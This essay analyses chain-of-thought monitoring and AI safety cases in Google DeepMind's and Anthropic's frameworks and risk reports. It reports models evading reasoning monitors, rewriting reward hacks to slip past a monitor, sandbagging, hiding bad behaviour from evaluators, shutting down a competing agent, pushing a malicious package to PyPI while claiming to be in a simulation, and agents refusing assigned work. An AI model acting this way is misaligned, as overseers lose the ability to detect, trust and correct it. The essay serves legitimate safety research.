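The stealth tests could help establish this if Google DeepMind ran each one with and without written reasoning. If Heron, the software agent from the previous section, can disable the log unnoticed only when it writes out a plan, a monitor can read that plan. If Heron does just as well without writing, the monitoring case fails for that task unless checks on its actions can catch it. In the Gemini 3 Pro tests, the company had the model reason and reflect in writing. That was the right choice for measuring the most the model could do, but the company reported no matching test without written reasoning.

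Google DeepMind did check whether the reasoning was readable, using measures that Emmons and colleagues had proposed. It found 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. These are excellent results for ordinary transcripts, but they provide little evidence about a model that is trying to hide something. In the same passage, Google DeepMind called reading a model's thoughts "a central aspect" of its framework's approach to misalignment, although the framework itself had described monitoring as only "one possible mitigation" two months earlier.

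Google DeepMind also disclosed that, with minor exceptions, it did not base training rewards on the model's thoughts, apart from a penalty for length. Korbak and colleagues had listed rewards for shorter reasoning among the pressures that could make reasoning less readable. Google DeepMind believed that its approach put little pressure on the model to write safe-looking thoughts that misrepresented its reasoning. It described the approach as conservative and expected it to change.

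The results for Argon are less reassuring. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive to do so, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance is what one would expect from Emmons and colleagues' argument, but Argon's frequent success is a marked change from 2025, when models needed substantial help to defeat monitoring. A monitor may still make the most demanding kinds of sabotage difficult for Argon, but a chain of thought that shows no sign of sabotage is weak evidence that the model isn't attempting an easier kind. These results come closer to testing level 2 than the earlier Gemini results did, and they appeared about five months after Google DeepMind removed level 2 from its framework.

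Google still uses chain-of-thought monitoring. In its Argon report, as thezvi describes it, the company ranks the technique among its most effective methods for controlling AI agents, combines it with monitoring of their actions, and has a dedicated team to respond to alerts. It avoids training models against these monitors so that the monitors remain useful. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* also reports that Google watches both Argon's reasoning and its actions so that it can stop the model when necessary.

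### Does the agent security plan fill the gap?

In the June 2026 plan, Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model's reasoning traces may not reflect its actual thinking. It therefore proposes to monitor the model's internal activations as well.

Level 2 lacked this kind of safeguard, which does not depend on what the model writes. But the plan has no formal link to any capability level. According to Kahn, the company labelled it version 0.1 and hopes to add it to the Frontier Safety Framework once it matures. In the framework's glossary, Google DeepMind's examples of safeguards include monitoring of inputs, outputs and chains of thought, but not of activations.

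It is also unclear how far the company has got with activation monitoring. John Flynn, its vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that much of the plan was already in place or under way, and mentioned access control, detection and chain-of-thought monitoring. The safeguards thezvi lists for Argon include "introspection probes", which presumably read the model's internal states. He lists them among the general filters that run while people use the model, but the safeguards he describes for controlling misaligned agents are chain-of-thought and action monitors.

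Google DeepMind has more experience with monitoring agents after they act. A prototype monitor has analysed about a million coding-agent tasks and passes suspicious cases to people for review. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood a request or were too eager to complete it. This is useful evidence that monitoring finds ordinary mistakes at scale, but these agents had no reason to hide what they were doing. A control evaluation would have to supply the harder cases, in which an agent tries to hide its actions.

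Research with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, may improve the monitors. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum under which the two organisations will study techniques for monitoring chains of thought. Google DeepMind will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, and they plan to publish joint findings. The announcement does not commit Google DeepMind to any course of action for a model whose chain of thought its monitors cannot follow.

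## Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases for ASL-4 models

Google DeepMind's framework leaves open how a developer could show that a model is safe once it is capable of sabotage and may get past a monitor that reads its reasoning. In a 2024 blog post, Anthropic sketched three possible ways to do this. The first relies on reading the model's internal states, the second on restricting and monitoring a model that may be hostile, and the third on showing that training does not reward deception. Only the third explicitly depends on the model's written reasoning, and it fails if that reasoning is unfaithful.

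The sketches are hypothetical examples. The post gives its author's opinions, which are not necessarily Anthropic's, and the author writes that "Nothing here constitutes a commitment or a plan." The author made up the experiments and their results to see what argument they would support. Even with these favourable results, the author thought none of the sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

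### What ASL-4 meant in 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) ties higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to stricter safeguards. When it took effect in October 2024, all the company's models were at ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic was still working out which abilities would call for ASL-4.

Its fullest description of ASL-4 was a guess in the policy's first version, from September 2023. Anthropic expected an ASL-4 model to meet at least one of three criteria:

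- AI models have become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- The model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although a focused human effort could still stop it.
- The model's weights would give a malicious AI development programme a massive boost.

Anthropic also guessed that ASL-4 would require an "affirmative case" that its models would not try on their own to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. In the October 2024 policy, it expected to require a similar case for any model that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically speed up AI progress. The sketches were attempts to work out how to make such a case, which nobody yet knew how to do.

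### Why incapability would no longer do

The sketches concern an imaginary developer whose model has triggered two kinds of warning test. The developer can't rule out that the model is able to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a weapon. It also can't rule out that the model is capable of sabotage, which Anthropic, following work by Benton and colleagues, divided into three threats:

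- *Sabotaging an organisation.* A model that a company uses widely does harm over many separate interactions, perhaps by planting subtle flaws in software or writing misleading summaries of experiments.
- *Hiding behaviour until deployment.* The model recognises a test and either underperforms on purpose or shows better motives than those it will later act on.
- *Undermining oversight.* The developer uses the model to grade or monitor AI systems, and it skews the results so that the developer releases an unsafe model, possibly a version of itself.

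Google DeepMind's incapability case works only as long as a model fails tests like these. A model that passes them might be able to distort the evaluations that the developer would normally use to measure the model's abilities and intentions. The developer must therefore show either that its procedures would withstand a model trying to defeat them, or that the model would not try.

All three sketches begin with some shared precautions. The most important is that the developer never trains against a measurement the safety case will rely on, such as the chain of thought or an internal sign of deception.

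As another precaution in every sketch, the developer reads transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was really trying. This gives written reasoning a small part in each sketch, though the author doesn't mention it. Like Google DeepMind's search for sandbagging, the check is weaker if the reasoning in the transcripts is unfaithful. The developer also has checks that don't depend on the text, such as training the model directly on the test and looking for a sudden drop in scores as models get larger.

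### The interpretability sketch

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The sketch uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal states into a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

The main claim is that the developer can see enough of the model's thinking to rule out all three kinds of sabotage. Two narrower claims support it: the model can't sabotage the organisation or its oversight without setting off a monitor that watches the features, and it can't behave differently in tests and in deployment without getting caught.

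To build the monitor, the developer lists concepts such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and finds the features that correspond to them. A feature for deception might be of moderate concern, and one for intent to carry out a harmful plan of high concern. If a high-concern feature activates, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. This fallback is clearer than any in Google DeepMind's framework, but it is the commitment of a hypothetical developer.

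For the claim about tests, the developer looks for a feature that tracks whether the model treats a statement as true. It tells the model that it is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring, and uses the feature to make the model believe this. It then does the same with the statement that the model is being tested. If the model scores no better when it believes it is unmonitored, it probably wasn't underperforming in the test. The developer also gives the model staged chances to misbehave, called honeypots, while it believes it is unmonitored, and in the sketch it never takes one.

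The supporting evidence comes from *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make malign to study them. In the imagined results, worrying features activate every time a model organism misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off prevents the harmful behaviour, which suggests that they help to cause it. Finally, a red team tries to build treacherous models that get past the whole procedure, and a blue team catches all of them.

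This argument still holds if the chain of thought is unfaithful or absent, though researchers would have less evidence when they investigated an alarm. Heron, the software agent in the earlier example, would set off the alarm by planning its nine small edits, whether or not it wrote the plan in its chain of thought. Long written reasoning could weaken the sketch, however. The author concedes that a model's internal representations might shift over a long context, until the model could reason strategically in ways that the known features no longer detect. A monitor that reads the text might be useful then.

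The author concedes several other weaknesses. A feature for harmful plans would probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort, and it may be hard to tell fiction from intent. The dictionary may lack an important feature, or the harm may come from a combination of features. A model might notice something odd when the developer manipulates its beliefs. It is also unclear what counts as a win for the blue team. If the team loses a round, repairs its procedure and wins every later round, it may only have learned to catch the red team's particular tricks.

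### The control sketch

In the control sketch, the developer accepts that its best model might be malign and limits the harm it could do. Anthropic expresses the idea as a product:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

The developer tries to make the second factor small enough that the product is tolerable even if the model is probably misaligned, and doesn't try to estimate the first.

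The developer does this by using the model only in settings that it has analysed for opportunities to cause harm. In each setting, it either has a trusted model, usually a weaker one, check every response or tests the powerful model beforehand with realistic honeypots. To measure how well the checking works, it trains an attacker to get harmful responses past the trusted model. The conclusion is that the powerful model cannot have more than an X% chance of doing serious harm without having more than a Y% chance of getting caught. The author leaves X and Y blank.

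The chain of thought could matter to this argument because the monitor may read it. The sketch sends all "responses" to the monitor but doesn't specify whether these include the chain of thought. If they do, the effect of unfaithful reasoning depends on how the developer trained the attacker. If the attacker learned to write innocent-looking reasoning, the test already covered unfaithfulness, and X and Y reflect this. If the attacker always wrote its plans openly, X and Y are too optimistic. If the chain of thought disappeared, the developer would have to repeat the test with a monitor that sees only actions and outputs. The argument would keep the same structure, but the new figures might justify far fewer uses of the model.

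The honeypot version depends less on written reasoning, because the developer can observe whether the model misbehaves. But the model must be unable to tell honeypots from real work, and the author thinks it is very hard to produce enough varied, realistic situations.

Control has other conceded weaknesses. The restrictions could cost the developer revenue and prevent very beneficial uses. The developer might also have to delay a model because it lacks a good enough monitor, even with almost no concrete evidence that the model is a threat. Control also doesn't establish how capable the model is. A model that hid its most dangerous abilities might never get a chance to use them under supervision, but could use them if someone stole it.

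### The incentives sketch

The incentives sketch comes closest to showing that a model is not malign, but its scope is much narrower. It covers only the threat of undermining oversight, because it is meant to provide a model that the developer can trust to monitor or grade other models.

The author starts from the idea that a model's early training on human writing teaches it to play many roles, some of them deceptive. Later training could make the deceptive roles more common. The sketch examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a *preference model* scores the answers and the main model learns to give answers that score well. The developer wants to know whether this process rewards strategic deception, meaning attempts to create a false belief because of what will follow from it. It runs an experiment:

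1. It gives the model a *secret scratchpad*, a chain of thought that the preference model can't see and that has no effect on the reward. Using prompts and some training, it gets the model to deceive between 10% and 90% of the time.
2. A weaker model reads each scratchpad and labels it deceptive or not. In the imagined result, the non-deceptive samples earn more reward on average.
3. The developer groups the scratchpads by content, in case some particular type of deception pays. None does better than the average non-deceptive group.
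4. It continues the training and finds that deception becomes steadily rarer.

The developer needs three assumptions to conclude from this result that the monitor is trustworthy. First, the model must not have been coherently deceptive before this stage of training. Second, any change that makes it more deceptive in deployment must also show up during training. Third, reasoning written on the scratchpad must be at least as powerful as any reasoning the model can do without writing it legibly. From the third assumption, the author derives the premise that if training rewards deception the model plans silently, it also rewards deception the model plans on the scratchpad. The developer can then measure the written kind and draw conclusions about both.

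Written reasoning is therefore evidence about the model's aims, but the argument also depends on an assumption about what the model can do without written reasoning. It does not require a monitor to read the scratchpad once the model is in use.

A small example shows how unfaithful reasoning would mislead the developer. Out of 100 answers, 60 are honest and earn an average reward of 6. Another 20 are deceptive, with the deception written out on the scratchpad, and average 5. The last 20 are deceptive with no mention of it on the scratchpad, and average 8. The labelling model counts these silent cases as honest, so the developer sees an average of 6.5 for "honest" answers and 5 for deceptive ones. The developer concludes that training discourages deception, but the deceptive answers actually average 6.5 and the honest ones 6. Further training would tend to make silent deception more common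 while the measured rate of deception fell. Grouping the scratchpads wouldn't help, because the silent cases look honest there too.

The scratchpad assumption rules this example out, so the argument depends on whether the assumption is true. It is plausible for deception that takes planning, since a model that can plan silently should do at least as well with written notes, but less plausible for deception that takes no planning, such as telling a rater what they want to hear. In its review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, METR (2025) raised the related possibility that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not make obvious, though it considered this unlikely.

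The author acknowledges that the scratchpad may be unfaithful and that the experiment itself could make it so. To reach the desired rate of deception, the developer may train directly on the scratchpad text, which can teach the model to write a certain kind of text regardless of its actual reasoning. The author leaves this problem for a full safety case to solve. Unless it is solved, the experiment gives no grounds for trusting the model. The developer also can't run the experiment without a scratchpad.

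Some weaknesses would remain even if the scratchpad were perfectly faithful. A model might deceive 1% of the time before this training and continue at the same rate afterwards. The author suggests this could be acceptable in a grader, because it would change the results by at most 1%. Training might also make the model rely more on planning, which could lead to scheming in situations the experiment didn't cover.

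### Could one sketch replace another?

The author presents the sketches separately for clarity but expects a real safety case to combine them. The author writes that the feature detectors from the interpretability sketch could give the control monitor a more powerful tool, and that the incentives sketch could justify trusting a stronger model as the control monitor.

Because of that second connection, the control sketch could depend on written reasoning even if its monitor never reads any. If the scratchpads turned out to be unfaithful, the developer would lose its reason for trusting the stronger monitor. The developer could return to a weaker monitor such as Claude 3, but that monitor might miss more of what a much more capable model does.

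The interpretability sketch is the best candidate to replace a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because it addresses all three threats and relies on the model's internal states rather than its text. The author doesn't name any sketch as a fallback for another. If feature dictionaries don't work well enough, the author suggests that supervised probes, which are detectors trained to spot a chosen property in those states, could support a broadly similar case. The incentives sketch can't replace either of the others because it covers neither sabotage of the organisation nor behaviour that the model hides until deployment.

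### What became of the techniques

By late 2025, Anthropic had given up on a related plan to make separate arguments from capability, alignment and control. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, called the idea "not that workable" at present. Bowman, who worked on the company's first sabotage report, thought that models could already do "quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare episodes of misalignment. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for control. Anthropic instead defended a few dozen smaller claims. Bowman also found that working with a real model exposed problems that hypothetical exercises had missed. For example, a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking affected two or three of the routes to catastrophe.

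Interpretability now has a more modest role than in the sketch. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic labelled its interpretability investigations "exploratory". In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed such investigations as one source of evidence alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing. The sketch's idea of manipulating a model's beliefs about tests survives in a changed form. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to recognising tests and measured how the model's behaviour changed. This avoided one of the sketch's doubtful steps, convincing the model of a particular statement.

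Anthropic has had trouble keeping the chain of thought out of its training. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that the training of Claude Opus 4 had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The company moved away from such training in later models, but in April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that such errors can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintended. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitorable reasoning.

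The company has also run a partial version of the contest between attackers and monitors. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of *reward hacks*, in which a model exploits a flaw in a training task to score well, to make the training monitor less likely to flag them. With one attempt, the model got none of the hacks below the level that Anthropic would treat as a severe issue. With up to ten rounds and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded with about 40% of them. Anthropic considered the longer contest unrealistically hard for the monitor because the company does not train models against it. That is reasonable, but it also shows how much the result depends on how the contest is set up, as the 2024 post had warned. Anthropic later clarified that the test covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

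For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked the central question of the incentives sketch without using a secret scratchpad. Before training, it checked whether any tasks encouraged the model to pursue goals far beyond the task, or made gaining power a useful way to score well. No task scored highly on either measure. This method avoids the problem of unfaithful reasoning because it examines the tasks rather than the model's account of itself. But it is incomplete, and Anthropic admitted that its broader checks had missed some faulty tasks.

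Anthropic has since replaced the scratchpad assumption with a weaker claim. In its report on Mythos Preview, it said that reading a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect attempts at harm. It argued only that if the text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it performed no worse, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording. The model gained a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3", so it can do some useful work unrelated to the text. Anthropic believes this work involves almost no steps that depend on earlier ones.

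The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it can't replace the 2024 assumption. It limits how complicated a model's deception can be without showing in the chain of thought, whereas the incentives sketch depends on whether training rewards any such deception, however simple. Anthropic notes that subtle underperformance on tests may not take much step-by-step reasoning.

A 2026 security incident shows how hard it can be to label a model's reasoning as honest or deceptive. Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, the public source of most Python software. According to Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A labelling model that read only the chain of thought, as in the incentives sketch, could easily have classed this as an honest mistake.

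## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy never mentions the chain of thought. The company relies on it instead in its risk reports, where it argues that particular models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. One of its main claims in a 2025 report was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning. In August 2026, it put more weight on evidence that its models have no dangerous aims. Anthropic has also disclosed that the code that calculates rewards had access to the reasoning of several models during training. It names other safeguards, but it has not promised to switch to any of them if the reasoning stops being readable.

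### From a required case to a regular report

Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The threshold for misalignment was AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate entry-level AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write the "affirmative case" described in the previous section.

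On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. For that reason, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 that day.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) starts from a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which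 the company does not consider hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the risk from Anthropic's models and explains whether the benefits justify it.

The affirmative case remains one of the recommendations. Anthropic thinks a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will, because AI systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

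The new arrangement is firmer in one respect, because Anthropic has to publish its analysis on a schedule rather than wait for a model to cross a threshold. But no finding in a Risk Report obliges the company to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the original policy, under which Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is a fair description of the safeguards, but Anthropic does make commitments about procedure.

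### Monitoring without the chain of thought

The newest edition is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Where the word "reasoning" appears in it, it refers to the company's own arguments. For misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic expects a developer's argument to combine some of the following:

- internal restrictions and code review that limit a model's opportunities for sabotage
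- tests showing that the model is not able to carry out irreversible sabotage
- "Monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally"
- evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage

A monitor that read only a model's commands would satisfy the third item. For this risk, Anthropic itself plans to describe its "monitoring practices" and the models' abilities and tendencies in its Risk Reports.

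Anthropic plans further measures for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It wants an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for concerning behaviour by staff or models. The logs could include chains of thought, but Anthropic does not specify this. It also plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", which is the policy's only reference to reading a model's internal states. Anthropic warns that at this level much of the key evidence, which would include written reasoning, may be suspect because AI systems could have manipulated it.

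Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses this wording on monitoring and interpretability, as do versions 3.0 and 3.4. Anthropic's listed changes for versions 3.2 and 3.3 concern other matters, such as external review and biological weapons. On the policy's web page, Anthropic mentions the chain of thought only as a way to improve test scores. In 2024, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting and might have underestimated its models' abilities.

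A policy can reasonably leave out a technique so that the policy does not become outdated if the technique fails. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid", and Google DeepMind had to soften its language within months of naming chain-of-thought monitoring as an effective safeguard. The disadvantage of leaving it out is that outsiders have no published standard for judging the monitoring.

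Anthropic partly makes up for this by promising to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. If the company described a chain-of-thought monitor and then switched it off, it would have to disclose this, usually in the next report.

However, the promise covers what Anthropic does, not how well it works. If a monitor keeps running while the text it reads becomes less informative, the provision does not apply, because Anthropic's practice has not changed. The decline should still appear in the next Risk Report, which must discuss how effective the company's safeguards are, but that report could be six months away. Anthropic must publish within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment risks than any it has publicly analysed. The decline would trigger this deadline only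 if the company noticed it and judged it serious.

### What the pilot report asked of Opus 4's reasoning

Anthropic first made a full argument of this kind in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. The policy did not require the report, because Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, but Anthropic wanted to practise the sort of argument it expected to need later. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and based this on three claims.

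| Claim about Opus 4 | Role of its written reasoning | Evidence that would remain without it |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Small | Test results, obvious mistakes in ordinary use, gradual improvement across earlier models |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Central | Its actions, system logs, its general unreliability |
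| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions | Partial | Audits of its behaviour, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, similarity to earlier models |

The second claim relies most on the chain of thought. Anthropic tested it in three ways, all involving some form of monitoring the model's reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a model works on a harmless main task while secretly completing a harmful side task. With extended thinking on (the mode in which it writes a long chain of thought), Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task, so it was much easier to catch than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. With extended thinking off, it did better than Sonnet 3.7.

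Anthropic considered every model's score low enough to support the claim, both with and without readable reasoning. However, Opus 4 looked safer relative to its predecessor when its reasoning was available.

The other two tests gave similar support. In one, Opus 4 had to deliberately do worse on machine-learning research without a weaker monitor noticing. It generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor caught it or did an adequate job. In the other, it had to choose how often to misbehave when only some of its actions would be checked. It did very badly in the conditions most like real use, though it was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored cases were obviously different. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability on any of the three tests.

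Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 had faked these failures. To do so, the model would have had to work out, without extended thinking, that it was in a test and that it should reason aloud to look harmless. It would also have had to hide its motive everywhere else that people and monitors were watching. This is the necessity argument from Korbak and colleagues, that a complicated deception should leave traces in the text.

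Anthropic expected Opus 4 to reason openly when a complex act of sabotage required it, but not to reveal every consideration behind its behaviour. The model's reasoning had not been consistently faithful in tests, and training had probably discouraged it from writing down harmful information. These omissions weaken the third claim more than the second, because the model's aims could be among the things it leaves out, while the second claim needs only enough of the plan to appear in the text.

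The company then examined nine pathways to catastrophe. A model could underperform slightly across a lot of safety research, sabotage a particular safety project, plant backdoors in code to help later models, or poison those models' training data. It could leak secrets to damage its developer, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also sabotage research at another well-resourced AI developer or decisions within a major government.

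For each pathway, Anthropic weighed what it knew about the model's abilities, its goals, the company's chances of detecting the behaviour, and any special circumstances. It found strong reassurance against pathways that need long, reliable and undetected work, and less against those that need only a single act. It was least able to rule out the leak, although it also thought this pathway the furthest removed from direct catastrophe. One would expect this pattern if readable reasoning provides much of the reassurance, because running a hidden copy of itself for weeks would take Opus 4 a lot of planning, while a leak could take one message.

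Bowman, who worked on the report, later explained why Anthropic had abandoned separate arguments from capability, alignment and control. The second claim, that Opus 4 is not good at hiding its reasoning, shows why the three are hard to separate. It is a claim about capability, but it also makes the audit of the model's goals more credible, because a model that can't hide its reasoning should reveal bad aims, and it gives monitors evidence to look for. If Opus 4 had been good at hiding its reasoning, all three arguments would have been weaker.

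### A different balance in 2026

Anthropic rearranged the argument in its next reports. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 begins with what the company would expect from experience with earlier models and from the incentives in training. It then presents an alignment assessment, an investigation of the model's behaviour and aims, and argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment. The sabotage argument in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) opens in the same order. The model's ability to hide now mattered mainly because it might have undermined the assessment.

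By April, Anthropic was also treating hidden reasoning as something to measure. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on opaque reasoning (reasoning that a model does not write out legibly) and on keeping secrets. The weaker claim about step-by-step reasoning, described in the previous section, comes from this update.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable. Its misalignment argument has eight main claims, none of which names the chain of thought. The wording of four of them shows where the company's confidence lies:

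- Claim 1: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which appear to be the abilities a model needs to misbehave unnoticed.
- Claim 3: severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- Claim 5: if the misalignment is known, or appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm.
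- Claim 6: if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

Claim 6 covers roughly the situation Google DeepMind had in mind with its instrumental reasoning levels, in which a model works against its developer throughout. Anthropic does not claim that its monitoring and other safeguards would reliably stop such a model. Anthropic relies mostly on Claim 3, that no such model exists. Claim 3 takes up about twelve pages of the report, and Claim 6 takes up less than one.

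Claim 3 has four supports, each weaker than the claim itself. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with deliberately adversarial training and the way it trained these particular models. Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. Both would miss it one time in 25 if they were independent, but could miss it as often as one time in five if they depended on the same misleading chain of thought.

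Redwood Research says that Anthropic's risk argument relies little on monitorability. If that is right, opaque written reasoning would remove only some of the evidence in the August version, mainly for Claim 1 and for the assessment of the models' aims. Anthropic would still have its record with earlier models, its tests of behaviour and its checks on actions.

The weakest remaining point is probably diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly poor work over a long period. No single action looks wrong, so monitoring actions helps little. Anthropic conceded in April that such underperformance might need little step-by-step reasoning, in which case monitoring the model's reasoning may not help much either. In its August report, Anthropic spends less than a page on this threat and claims that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated.

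Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers think. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's further caution that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, which would make the company less confident that they can't exploit the gaps.

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to the models' behaviour in tests, including cybersecurity tests. In one experiment, Mythos 5 shared a workspace with competing agents and shut one of them down. It also hid some of its bad behaviour from evaluators.

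After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic's investigators used the chain of thought to help understand what had gone wrong. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation. Anthropic compared these claims with the evidence available to the model and did not accept them as an excuse. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems behind the incidents, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

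### When rewards could see the reasoning

Anthropic has disclosed three cases in which training may have made the chain of thought less trustworthy. The first involved Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not publish a figure for how much training was affected, though it shared further details with METR. At the time, Anthropic had no strict policy against this kind of training pressure, but it had moved away from the practice in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely on their reasoning somewhat more.

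The second was the technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a training task). The third concerned Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Webull reports that an estimated 2.7% of these models' episodes were affected, a figure Anthropic described as a lower bound. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

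The drop from 8% to 2.7% suggests progress but doesn't establish it, because it relies on a lower bound. The share also doesn't measure how much harm the exposure did. Suppose a grader deducts points whenever it finds an admission that the model skipped some tests. The model may learn to leave the admission out of its answer and, if the grader also reads the chain of thought, out of that too. A grader that only checks whether the program runs would teach the model nothing about hiding, even if it had access to the same text. A few episodes with the first grader could therefore matter more than many with the second.

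Redwood Research also warns that if Anthropic uses an affected model's reasoning to start off the training of a later one, the later model could partly inherit the habit of disguising its thoughts. Better controls on new training would not remove what a model had already picked up.

These disclosures do not seem to have changed Anthropic's conclusions much. For Opus 4, the company lowered its expectations of faithfulness but still thought it very unlikely that deception had distorted its second claim. ITmedia attributes the increase in the August rating to the models' behaviour. Redwood doesn't regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because preserving monitorability was not a top priority for the company. But the errors make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the reasoning later if the evidence about the models' aims gets weaker. OpenAI, by contrast, now has a rule that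 graders do not see the reasoning.

The August report describes other lapses. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. According to Webull, Claude agents also refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Gaps in monitoring like these leave a risk even when a model's reasoning is perfectly readable.

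### Who checks the argument

Anthropic asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team to review the 2025 pilot report. It let both see the passages it had removed from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. In response to the reviews, Anthropic edited the report to clarify the existing situation, not to add safeguards. Tests based on written reasoning would still struggle to rule out the "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that METR was worried about.

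METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument was sound but could not test a monitor or inspect chains of thought themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions.

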